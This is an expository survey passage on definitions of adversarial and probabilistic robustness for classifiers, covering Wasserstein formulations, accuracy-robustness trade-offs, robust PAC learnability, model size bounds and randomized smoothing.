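Adversarial risk can also be defined as the highest error an adversary can cause by changing the distribution of each class. In one version, the adversary uses a transport map, a fixed rule that sends each input of a class to a perturbed input within distance ε. In another, it uses a Markov kernel, which lets it choose the perturbed input at random within that distance. The most general version lets the adversary replace each class's distribution with any other within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of ε, which means that one can be rearranged into the other without moving any probability further than ε.

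Each of these adversaries can do everything the previous one can, so the risk never decreases from one to the next. Pydi and Jog prove that for every Borel decision region, with probabilities extended to the larger family of sets, the transport-map and Wasserstein versions both equal the risk defined by expansions. The Markov-kernel version lies between those two, so it is equal to them as well. For a general loss instead of a count of errors, all four risks are equal if the loss is upper semicontinuous in the input, as every continuous loss is.

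This equivalence means that adversarial risk is also an upper bound on the ordinary error after certain changes in the distribution. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the inputs of each class spread out evenly until the gap between 0.35 and 0.65 disappears. No input has to move further than 0.15. At that radius, the corrupted-instance risk on the original data is about 2.9%, so the error after the change, which is 2%, cannot exceed that figure.

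However, the change must be small for every input. If 1% of future images come from a new kind of camera and look completely different, the ∞-Wasserstein distance is large, even though the other 99% stay the same. The equivalence also assumes that the class proportions do not change.

### Perturbing the model instead of the input

Two papers from 2026 keep the input fixed and perturb the classifier's learned probability distribution. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) defines the robustness of a prediction as the smallest perturbation of that distribution that could change the predicted class. The learned distribution can differ from the true one because the data have shifted, the model has the wrong form, or training involves chance. A prediction that stays the same under large perturbations is less sensitive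 to all of these errors.

Their method works for two types of classifier that model the inputs and classes jointly. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, extend the idea to any classifier that outputs class probabilities. They measure how far apart two distributions are by comparing the odds between every pair of events. With this distance, the robustness of a prediction depends only on the two highest class probabilities p₁ and p₂:

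$$r(x) = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1}$$

This is the margin divided by the top probability. For probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, r is about 0.71. The top class is 3.5 times as likely as the runner-up, so a distribution must change some odds by a factor of at least 3.5 to favour another class. For probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a factor of about 1.04 is enough.

If the distance between the true and learned distributions is less than r(x), the classifier predicts the class that is truly most likely at x. This guarantee is conditional, because nobody knows the true distance. In practice, r(x) is used to rank predictions by how much to trust them. In experiments by Lassance and De Bock, accuracy rose when they discarded the predictions with the lowest r(x).

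This kind of robustness does not protect against adversarial examples. The formula uses only the probabilities at x, so two networks that give the same probabilities there have the same r, even if one changes its prediction when a pixel's value changes by a thousandth. Overconfidence in the classifier also inflates r. A network that wrongly gives a class a probability of 99% gets an r of about 0.99, so Lassance and De Bock recommend calibrating the probabilities first.

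## Whether an accurate classifier can satisfy the definition and be learned

A definition of robustness is a poor goal for training if it excludes accurate classifiers, or if no algorithm can find the classifiers that satisfy it.

### What a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies

A perfect classifier always satisfies the error-region definition, but it can satisfy CR and SCR at every input that occurs only if inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart. SR and LR don't require this separation. In the one-dimensional example, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true boundary at 0.50, let the score of class 1 be x and the score of class 0 be 1 − x. This classifier is right on both sides of the boundary and satisfies LR with L = 1. At a radius of 0.1, it also satisfies SR with δ = 0.1. A stricter δ lowers confidence but not accuracy. For δ = 0.01, the score of class 1 can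 be 0.5 + 0.1(x − 0.5), which stays between 0.45 and 0.55.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore concerns definitions that require a constant class throughout the ball.

### A distribution in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust in the corrupted-instance sense. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature is strongly related to the label, and d others are weakly related to it:

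$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(sy,\,1)$$

Each weak feature has a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of s or −s, depending on the label y. Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and s is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as y only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

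Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is 2s. Moving all the weak features against the label shifts their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and reduces the classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature x₁ changes little, for instance from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the adversary.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this choice. If its accuracy is at least 1 − α, its accuracy under attack is at most

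$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\alpha$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 99.9% accuracy has at most 1.9%.

After the attack, an input with label +1 has weak features that look like those of class −1, but its x₁ is still +1 in 95% of cases. An unattacked input of class −1 looks the same in the 5% of cases where its x₁ is misleading. The classifier has to answer +1 on such inputs to be robust and −1 to be accurate. They are 19 times as common under attack as without it, which is where the factor comes from. A classifier with a small ordinary error can therefore be correct on only a small share of attacked inputs. More data does not help, because the conflict remains even when the whole distribution is known.

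Tsipras and colleagues also observed a conflict between robustness and accuracy in trained networks. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when they trained on the full datasets.

The error-region definition doesn't directly apply to this distribution, because the same input can carry either label. The Bayes classifier's prediction is the closest substitute for the true class, since this classifier picks the more likely label at each input and so has the highest possible accuracy. If we treat its predictions as the true classes, the Bayes classifier has zero risk and the conflict disappears. The classifier that uses only x₁ now has a risk above 99%, because the adversary can nearly always move the weak features far enough to outweigh x₁.

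The right verdict depends on what the label means. If y records whether a file is malicious, an attacker who changes 10,000 incidental statistics has not made the file safe, so the right answer is still y and the corrupted-instance definition fits. If the label only summarises the features, as a grade summarises exam marks, changing the features can change the right answer, and the error-region definition fits better.

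### Distances between classes in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classification does not have this problem. They measured the L∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, next to the 2ε that CR requires.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
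|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

These figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as three of the 73,257 SVHN training images.

Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. At an input of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. A perturbation shorter than r changes each score by less than 1, so y's score remains the lowest. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training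 methods and is not inherent in image classification.

Whether an accurate classifier can satisfy the definition depends on the radius. Some networks have been certified on MNIST at a radius of 0.4. No classifier can satisfy the true-class version of CR at every training image at that radius, because images with different labels would have to be at least 0.8 apart, and two of them are only 0.737 apart.

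A more serious problem is that a sample can look well separated even if the distribution is not. Suppose someone draws 50,000 inputs from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features. The smallest L∞ distance between the two classes in the sample is almost certainly above 4, because two random inputs almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That distance is more than 60 times the adversary's radius of 0.06, while the largest such ratio in the table is 36, for Restricted ImageNet. Yet no classifier can correctly classify more than 95% of inputs from this distribution under attack.

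Yang and colleagues object that the classes in that distribution are not separated, because normal distributions overlap. This is true, but their measurements on images could not have detected such an overlap. They acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. The measurements also do not establish the true class of images outside the dataset, so they do not rule out the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues, which people assign to a new class.

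Their 2020 experiments give better evidence that learning is part of the problem. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood a ten-step attack on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. The network therefore largely met the definition on images it had seen, but not on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap. The network that best withstood attacks used dropout and reached 52% accuracy under attack and 85% without one, compared with 0% and 94% for ordinary training.

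### Radii that depend on the data

A single radius works badly when the classes are close together in some places and far apart in others. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example with four equally likely points in the plane. One class contains (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9), and the other contains (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2). At any radius above 0.1, the balls around the two points on the left overlap, so any classifier must fail at one of them. At radius 0.1, a horizontal boundary at height 1 is optimal, but it passes within 0.1 of (1, 0.9), although there is room to keep a distance of 0.55.

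Chowdhury and Urner also show how to choose a single radius for a known distribution. Let Φ(r) be the probability that an input lies within r of the Bayes classifier's boundary. If Φ(r) is at most α, then the Bayes classifier's corrupted-instance risk at radius r and the ordinary error of the most robust classifier are each within α of the lowest possible. At a slightly larger radius, accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose half the inputs are at 0 with class 0 and half are at 1 with class 1. Up to a radius of 0.5, one classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust. Above 0.5, the balls around the two points overlap, so every classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at least one half, and a constant classifier achieves that minimum.

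Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the fixed ball by a region that depends on the data. Let μ⁺ be the set of inputs that occur and are more likely to have label +1, and μ⁻ the set of those more likely to have label −1. Their neighbourhood-preserving classifier gives every possible input, including those that never occur, the label of the closer set:

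$$g(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \ \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu^+) \le \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu^-) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An input x in μ⁺ then has to keep its class throughout the region

$$V_x = \{x' :\ \|x'-x\| < \mathrm{dist}(x',\mu^-)\}$$

This region, V_x, contains every point that is closer to x than to the opposing class, and the region for an input in μ⁻ is defined the same way. Inputs at which both labels are equally likely belong to the opposing class for both labels, and each one's region is a single point. V_x includes the ball around x whose radius is half the distance to the opposing class, and extends further in directions that lead away from that class. For the point (1, 0.9), this ball has radius 0.55.

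A classifier can be robust in this sense without losing accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that the share of inputs for which g gives the right label throughout V_x equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input, although one can have larger regions around some inputs and smaller ones around others.

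Chowdhury and Urner define a similar adaptive loss. A classifier h fails at x if it gets the label wrong, or if the largest ball on which the Bayes classifier is constant does not fit inside the largest ball on which h is constant:

$$\ell(h,x,y) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad h(x) \ne y \ \ \text{or} \ \ B^{\text{Bayes}}(x) \not\subseteq B^{h}(x)$$

For the Bayes classifier itself, this is the same as the ordinary error.

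These definitions require knowledge of the distribution, which nobody has for real images. Chowdhury and Urner's substitute uses the nearest training example with a different label:

$$\text{radius at } x_i \ =\ \tfrac12 \min_{j:\ y_j \ne y_i} \|x_j - x_i\|$$

The factor of one half keeps balls with different labels from overlapping. In the four-point example, this gives radii of 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. But a sample may lack the closest members of the opposing class, so the distance measured from it can be too large but never too small. In the sample of 50,000 inputs from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the estimated L∞ radius would be above 2 everywhere, more than 30 times the radius at which accuracy and robustness conflict.

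In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) argue that the estimated radii are still safe to train with when every input has only one possible label. They prove that adding random points from balls of these radii to the training set does not stop a nearest-neighbour classifier from reaching the lowest possible error as the data grow. The 2021 version of the proof uses a sample size of more than 3ⁿ for inputs with n numbers, or about 10³⁷⁴ for an MNIST image, though far fewer examples may be enough.

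Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that some standard methods approach their ideal classifier on regions slightly smaller than V_x. For a classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest training examples, k has to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of training examples, because a single wrong prediction anywhere in V_x makes the classifier non-robust at x. Ordinary accuracy allows k to grow more slowly, because a few scattered wrong predictions hardly affect the average error.

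Data-dependent radii avoid the conflict, but they can make the guarantee very small. With evenly spread inputs and a true boundary at 0.50, the region around the input 0.499 extends only 0.0005 towards the boundary. The perfect classifier counts as robust there, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can leave that region. Unlike a fixed radius, which describes what an attacker can do, a data-dependent radius depends on how close the input is to another class. Anyone who reports robustness with data-dependent radii should therefore also report how large they are.

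*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang et al., 2022) changes the required output instead of the region. Its definition requires a robust model's output to follow the true class probabilities as the input moves, whereas the usual definitions require it to stay the same. This extends the error-region idea from classes to probabilities, and it raises the same question of how to determine the truth at perturbed inputs.

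### Learning a robust classifier from examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learning algorithm may be unable to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a family of distributions for which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists and an algorithm can find a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. The linear classifier uses a single coordinate, whose sign always matches the label. If an adversary can overwrite this coordinate, a robust classifier has to rely on the others, and the label may be any function of them. Thirty other coordinates with two possible values each have about a billion combinations, and each example gives the label of only one.

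The standard way to make learnability precise is Valiant's theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner knows that the true rule c belongs to some class of rules, but does not know which one it is. It receives m random examples from an unknown distribution D, labelled by c, and outputs a classifier h. The class is learnable if some algorithm achieves

$$\Pr\big[\,\mathrm{Risk}(h,c) \le \alpha\,\big] \ \ge\ 1-\beta$$

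for every rule in the class, every distribution, and every choice of α and β above 0. Here α is the permitted error and β the permitted chance of an unrepresentative sample. Learning is efficient in terms of data if m grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/α, 1/β and the number n of input bits.

In ordinary PAC learning, the risk is the probability of a wrong prediction. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) replaces it with the error-region risk against an adversary who can flip a limited number of bits. The paper allows the learner unlimited computing time, so its negative results come from a lack of information.

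### Two rules that a sample cannot tell apart

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that if an adversary can flip one bit, only trivial classes can be learned efficiently under every distribution. A trivial class contains at most two rules, and if it contains two, they disagree on every input. Suppose instead that a class contains one rule that outputs the first bit of the input and another that outputs the second, and that these two bits are always equal under D. The rules then agree on every example, so a learner cannot tell from any sample which one is true. But if an adversary flips the first bit of an input drawn from D, the rules disagree on the altered input.

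Whatever classifier h the learner outputs, it must contradict at least one of the rules at that perturbed input. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}(h,c_1) + \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}(h,c_2) \ \ge\ \mathrm{Risk}^{\mathrm{ER}}(c_1,c_2) = 1$$

so h has a risk of at least 1/2 for one of the two. An ordinary PAC learner has no trouble here, because either rule has zero ordinary error.

Monotone conjunctions cause a similar problem even without an artificial distribution, when all bits are random. Suppose two rules each require 40 bits to be 1, with no bits in common. A random input satisfies a given rule with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so in a sample of a million examples, all labels will almost certainly be 0 whichever rule is true. An adversary who can flip up to 20 bits can make at least half of all inputs satisfy the second rule, because those inputs already have 20 or more ones among its 40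 bits. The first rule still outputs 0 for nearly all of these altered inputs. The risk of one rule measured against the other is therefore about 1/2 or more, and any classifier learned from the sample has a risk of at least about 1/4 measured against one of them.

Gourdeau and colleagues generalize this by proving that, under uniformly random inputs, no algorithm can learn monotone conjunctions efficiently if the adversary's budget grows faster than log n. No other algorithm could have identified a long rule from the samples in the earlier FIND-S experiment either.

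Efficient learning is possible if the budget grows no faster than log n. Roughly, a short rule produces enough examples of class 1 for the learner to identify the rule exactly. If the rule is long, an adversary with few flips can rarely make an input satisfy it, so always predicting 0 is nearly as good as knowing the rule. The result also holds for other distributions where flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

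In later work, Gourdeau showed that the number of examples must grow at least exponentially with the adversary's budget, for monotone conjunctions and for any larger class that includes them, such as linear classifiers. Under uniformly random inputs, this remains true even if the learner may ask for the true label of any point near a training example. With a stronger kind of query, the learner proposes a classifier, and an oracle either confirms that it agrees with the true rule everywhere within some distance of a training example or returns a counterexample. Robust learning is then possible for every distribution if that distance equals the adversary's budget, but impossible for many classes if it is smaller. This approach leaves much of the task to the oracle, which has to find the mistakes that an adversary would exploit.

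### Learning under the corrupted-instance definition

The corrupted-instance definition avoids this obstacle because it uses only the labels of original inputs. Suppose the first three bits are equal in every original input and the true rule outputs the first bit. A classifier that takes a majority vote among the three bits has zero corrupted-instance risk against one flip. Under the error-region definition, its risk is 1, because flipping the first bit changes the true class but not the vote. The learner can find the majority vote from examples but cannot tell from them which of the three bits determines the true class.

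With a finite class of rules, this definition can require little data. Whether a rule h fails at a training example depends only on h and the example's label, so a learner can measure each rule's risk on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all rules at once, shows that about 14,600 examples are enough to estimate the corrupted-instance risk of all 2¹⁰⁰ monotone conjunctions on 100 bits to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This holds for every distribution and every budget. The learner can then choose the rule with the lowest measured risk, but that risk may still be high, since even the true rule can have a high risk under this definition.

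Finding the best rule can also take too much computing time under either definition. Gourdeau and colleagues show this by taking any problem that is too hard to learn in a reasonable time, repeating each input bit 2k + 1 times, and adding the label as a final bit. An ordinary learner can read the label from the final bit. An adversary with k flips can change that bit but cannot change the majority in any group of copies, so a robust classifier exists, but finding it requires the learner to solve the original hard problem.

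### How many parameters a stable classifier needs

Model size can be another obstacle. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a classifier that fits its training data and keeps its predictions stable needs far more parameters than there are training examples. The paper measures this stability by class stability S(h), the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. This is the prediction-change robustness of Diochnos and colleagues, so a high value does not mean that the predictions are right.

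The theorem makes two main assumptions. One is isoperimetry: every function of the input with Lipschitz constant 1 must stay close to its mean, with

$$\Pr\big[\,|g(x) - \mathbb{E}[g]| \ge t\,\big] \ \le\ 2e^{-nt^2/(2\kappa)}$$

where n is the number of input dimensions and κ is a constant of the distribution. Normal distributions and the uniform distribution on a sphere satisfy this. The other assumption is that every classifier the model can represent has a true error of at least α, because of noisy labels or because the model has the wrong form.

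Let N be the number of parameters and m the number of training examples, with N at least m and m large enough. (The basic theorem covers a finite set of classifiers, and N stands for the logarithm of their number.) With high probability, every classifier whose training error is at least α below the lowest achievable true error satisfies

$$S(h) \ <\ \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa N}{mn}}\,,\ \ \sqrt{\frac{8\kappa}{n}\log\frac{6K}{\alpha}}\right\}$$

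where K is an unspecified constant. If N is close to m, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the stability is low for inputs with many dimensions. For the bound to permit a stability that doesn't shrink as n grows, N has to be on the order of mn. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million parameters. This number gives only the order of growth, because K is unknown, and n might be replaced by a smaller effective dimension if the images lie near a low-dimensional surface.

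The theorem applies only to classifiers whose training error is below the lowest achievable true error, which means that they have fitted some of the noise in their sample. A small model that does not fit the noise can still be stable. A constant classifier, for example, is perfectly stable and has hardly any parameters.

Isoperimetry also limits stability, however many parameters the model has. Suppose a classifier assigns half of the probability to each of two classes. The distance from an input to a given class is then zero half of the time and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so isoperimetry keeps its mean below about 1.7√(κ/n). Adding the mean distances for the two classes gives a stability of at most about 3.3√(κ/n). Under a single isoperimetric distribution, a classifier can therefore be much more stable than this only if it gives nearly all inputs the same class. Von Berg and colleagues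 note that their framework extends to mixtures of such distributions, which are more realistic for separate classes of images.

They also extend the result to infinitely many classifiers by using a stricter measure, the score's average distance from zero divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. For a classifier that predicts the sign of a single score, this measure is the average radius that the margin argument guarantees, and it never exceeds the class stability.

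In their experiments, networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer reached at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Wider networks were more stable, and stability rose with test accuracy, while the size of the weights did not follow test accuracy in the same way. The trend agrees with the theorem but does not test its assumptions, since nobody has established that these images satisfy isoperimetry. The measured stability is probably too high, because the researchers estimated each distance with an attack, which can miss the nearest point where the prediction changes.

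## Whether all perturbations count or only most of them

CR, SCR, SR, LR and adversarial risk are worst-case definitions, so an input fails if even one point in its ε-ball does, however rare such points are. Probabilistic definitions instead draw the perturbation at random and measure how often the classifier fails. Unlike the worst-case definitions, they require a distribution P of perturbations, such as the uniform distribution over the ball.

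### From the worst perturbation to the average

For an input x with true label y, the failure probability is

$$p_{\text{fail}}(x) = \Pr_{r \sim P}\left[h(x+r) \ne y\right]$$

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, tolerate errors on a share ρ (rho) of the perturbations. The risk is then the share of inputs that exceed this tolerance:

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\,p_{\text{fail}}(x) > \rho\,\right]$$

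Wang and colleagues use no threshold and average the failure probability over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\,p_{\text{fail}}(x)\,\right]$$

The total statistical robustness metric is the ordinary error rate on randomly perturbed inputs, so despite its name, a lower value is better. If the test set is large, one random perturbation per input is enough to estimate it, because the errors of the individual estimates average out.

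These measures can rank two networks differently. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that reads medical images and is immune to attack on 80% of them, but often misclassifies the other 20% when random noise is added. They prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it is immune on far fewer images. Suppose the first network fails on half the perturbations of its weak images, and the second fails on exactly 5% of the perturbations of every image. The first network is then immune on 80% of images and the second on none, but the first withstands only 90% of random perturbations overall, compared with 95% for the second.

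| Measure | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Images with any failure in the ball | 20% | 100% |
| Images that fail on more than 1% of perturbations | 20% | 100% |
| Images that fail on more than 10% of perturbations | 20% | 0% |
| Mean failure probability | 10% | 5% |

A hospital whose scanners add such noise would get twice as many errors from the first network as from the second. The ranking reverses when the tolerance ρ reaches 5%.

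If a share s of inputs have a failure probability above the tolerance ρ, the mean failure probability is at most s + ρ. The share s is also at most the mean divided by ρ, so if the mean is 0.1% and ρ is 1%, no more than 10% of inputs can fail on more than 1% of their perturbations. A classifier that meets the definition still meets it when ρ is raised, but it may stop meeting it when the radius shrinks, which can't happen with CR.

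### Between the worst loss and the mean loss

Training requires a loss ℓ that changes smoothly, so Robey and colleagues extend their definition from errors to losses. Their ρ-essential supremum is the lowest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations:

$$u_\rho(x) = \inf\left\{u:\ \Pr_{r \sim P}\left[\ell(x+r, y) > u\right] \le \rho\right\}$$

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a different scale, on which a parameter q determines how much the high losses count:

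$$\|\ell\|_q = \left(\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P}\left[\ell(x+r, y)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}$$

The q-norm of the loss equals the mean loss at q = 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows. Suppose the loss is 5 on 2% of the perturbations and 0.1 on the rest. The mean is about 0.2, and the q-norm is 3.4 for q = 10 and 4.8 for q = 100. The ρ-essential supremum is 5 for ρ below 2% and 0.1 for ρ of 2% or more.

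Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose because it has no clear relation to robustness, whereas ρ is a share of perturbations. But a quantile does not reflect how large the tolerated losses are, and it is hard to optimise. For training, they replace it with the mean loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example with ρ = 5%, the CVaR is 2.06, while the quantile is 0.1.

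The choice of q can decide which network looks more robust. Rice and colleagues measured the loss of CIFAR-10 networks over an L∞ ball of radius 0.03:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The noise-trained network has the lowest loss up to q = 10, and the adversarially trained one has the lowest from q = 100.

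Robustness is hard to measure at large values of q because random draws rarely hit the perturbations with the highest losses. For the ordinary network at q = 1,000, plain random sampling gave an estimate of 1.2. Rice and colleagues obtained the 4.99 in the table with a sampler that starts from typical perturbations and gradually moves towards those with higher losses.

### Random pairs of close inputs

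Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, apply the same relaxation to the Lipschitz property. They consider local robustness too weak because it covers only chosen inputs, and global robustness too strong for real networks. Their definition draws two inputs from the data distribution and considers only pairs within ε of each other:

$$\Pr_{x, x' \sim D}\Big[\,\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le L\,\|x'-x\| \ \Big|\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon\,\Big] \ \ge\ 1-\rho$$

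In other words, at most a share ρ of close pairs may violate the Lipschitz bound.

A useful classifier can satisfy this definition, whereas global CR allows only constant classifiers. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the score jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.50. This function is not Lipschitz for any L. But with ε = 0.01, only about 0.5% of close pairs lie on opposite sides of the jump, so the definition holds with ρ = 0.01 for every L, including L = 0. The exempted pairs are next to the boundary, and an attacker would look for those pairs.

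The definition requires no separate distribution of perturbations, but close pairs must occur in the data. If images of 784 pixels were uniformly random, two would lie within an L∞ distance of 0.1 with probability about 10⁻⁵⁶⁵. Real images are less scattered, but a photograph and its noisy copy count as a pair only if D produces both. Mangal and colleagues propose an algorithm that encloses the violating pairs in polyhedra and samples inside them, but they had not yet evaluated it.

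### A flat boundary in 784 dimensions

The gap between the worst perturbation and a random one grows with the number of input dimensions. Suppose an image of 784 pixels lies at an L2 distance of 0.2 from a flat decision boundary. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 needs only a fifth of it to move the image straight to the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) bases its measure of adversarial robustness on this shortest distance and defines robustness to random uniform noise separately.

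Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) notes that in high dimensions such noise is spread almost uniformly over a sphere of radius σ√n. For n = 784 this radius is 28σ, so noise of typical length 1 has σ = 1/28, or about 0.036. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. It has to exceed 0.2, which is 5.6 standard deviations:

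$$\Pr[\text{crossing}] = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.2}{1/28}\right) = \Phi(-5.6) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The noise crosses the boundary about once in 100 million draws, even though it is five times as long as the distance to the boundary. With the same typical length, it would cross 42% of the time in one dimension and 2.3% of the time in 100 dimensions.

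Someone who faces an attacker should go by the distance of 0.2, because an attacker who knows the network does not choose a direction at random. The crossing probability matters only if the attacker keeps trying random noise, which would take about 100 million attempts to succeed.

The crossing probability is the relevant figure for someone who faces sensor noise of this kind. If a camera took 30 images a second, all this close to the boundary, noise would push one across it about once every five weeks. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do. The distance of 0.2 alone would make the network look far more fragile than it is in this use.

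Wang and colleagues measured a similar gap in a CIFAR-10 network trained on uniform L∞ noise. The network classified 92.4% of test images correctly under such noise, but only 0.2% under attack at the same radius. A flat decision boundary shows why this is possible. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image have weights of equal size, an L∞ attacker can shift the score by √(3 × 3,072) = 96 times the standard deviation caused by uniform noise of the same radius.

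### How the verdict depends on the distribution

The figure of 1 in 100 million assumes that the noise at each pixel is independent, but a change in exposure shifts all pixels together. Suppose the noise changes every pixel by the same random amount and its typical length is still 1. If brightening the image is the shortest way to the boundary, the noise crosses the boundary 42% of the time, as in one dimension. If the boundary runs parallel to the direction of brightening, the noise never crosses it. The image, its distance to the boundary and the typical length of the noise are the same in all three cases.

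Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained networks, tested this dependence on CIFAR-10. At a noise level of 0.1, an ordinary network kept the right class for 61.7% of perturbations under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.2% under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. An adversarially trained network varied much less, from 96.6% to 94.3%. (Part of the difference may come from the amount of noise and not its shape. Uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would be considerably stronger.)

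Wang and colleagues recommend a distribution that gives some probability to every perturbation of concern. They do not think it has to model real disturbances exactly, which is usually infeasible, and they found that training with noise stronger than expected generally works well. This is good advice for training, but a claim such as "fails once in a million cases" is only as accurate as the distribution used to calculate it.

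Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore take the lowest score over a whole set 𝒫 of distributions:

$$\inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \Pr_{r \sim P}\left[h(x+r) = y\right]$$

If the set of distributions contains only independent noise and the exposure change that crosses the decision boundary 42% of the time, the result is 58%. If it contains every distribution on the ball, one of them puts all its probability on the worst perturbation, so the definition becomes the worst-case one. A search limited to mixtures of Gaussians can miss the worst distribution, so the estimate may be higher than the true minimum.

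### Randomized smoothing

Random noise can also provide a guarantee against every perturbation within a radius, but for a different classifier. Randomized smoothing turns a classifier h into a new classifier g that takes a vote. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, has h classify each copy, and returns the most common class:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[h(x+z) = c\right]$$

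If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, then g returns that class for every x′ with

$$\|x'-x\|_2 \ <\ \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves x by a vector r. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the question is how many votes the winning class can lose. At each point, the ratio between the new and old densities of the cloud depends only on the point's position along r, and is lowest at the points furthest back. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, the set with share p that loses the most probability therefore consists of the points furthest back. This set has a flat boundary perpendicular to r, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) in front of x. After the move, the boundary is closer to the centre of the cloud by the length of r, so the class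 keeps at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|r\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the votes. This is more than half as long as r is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p).

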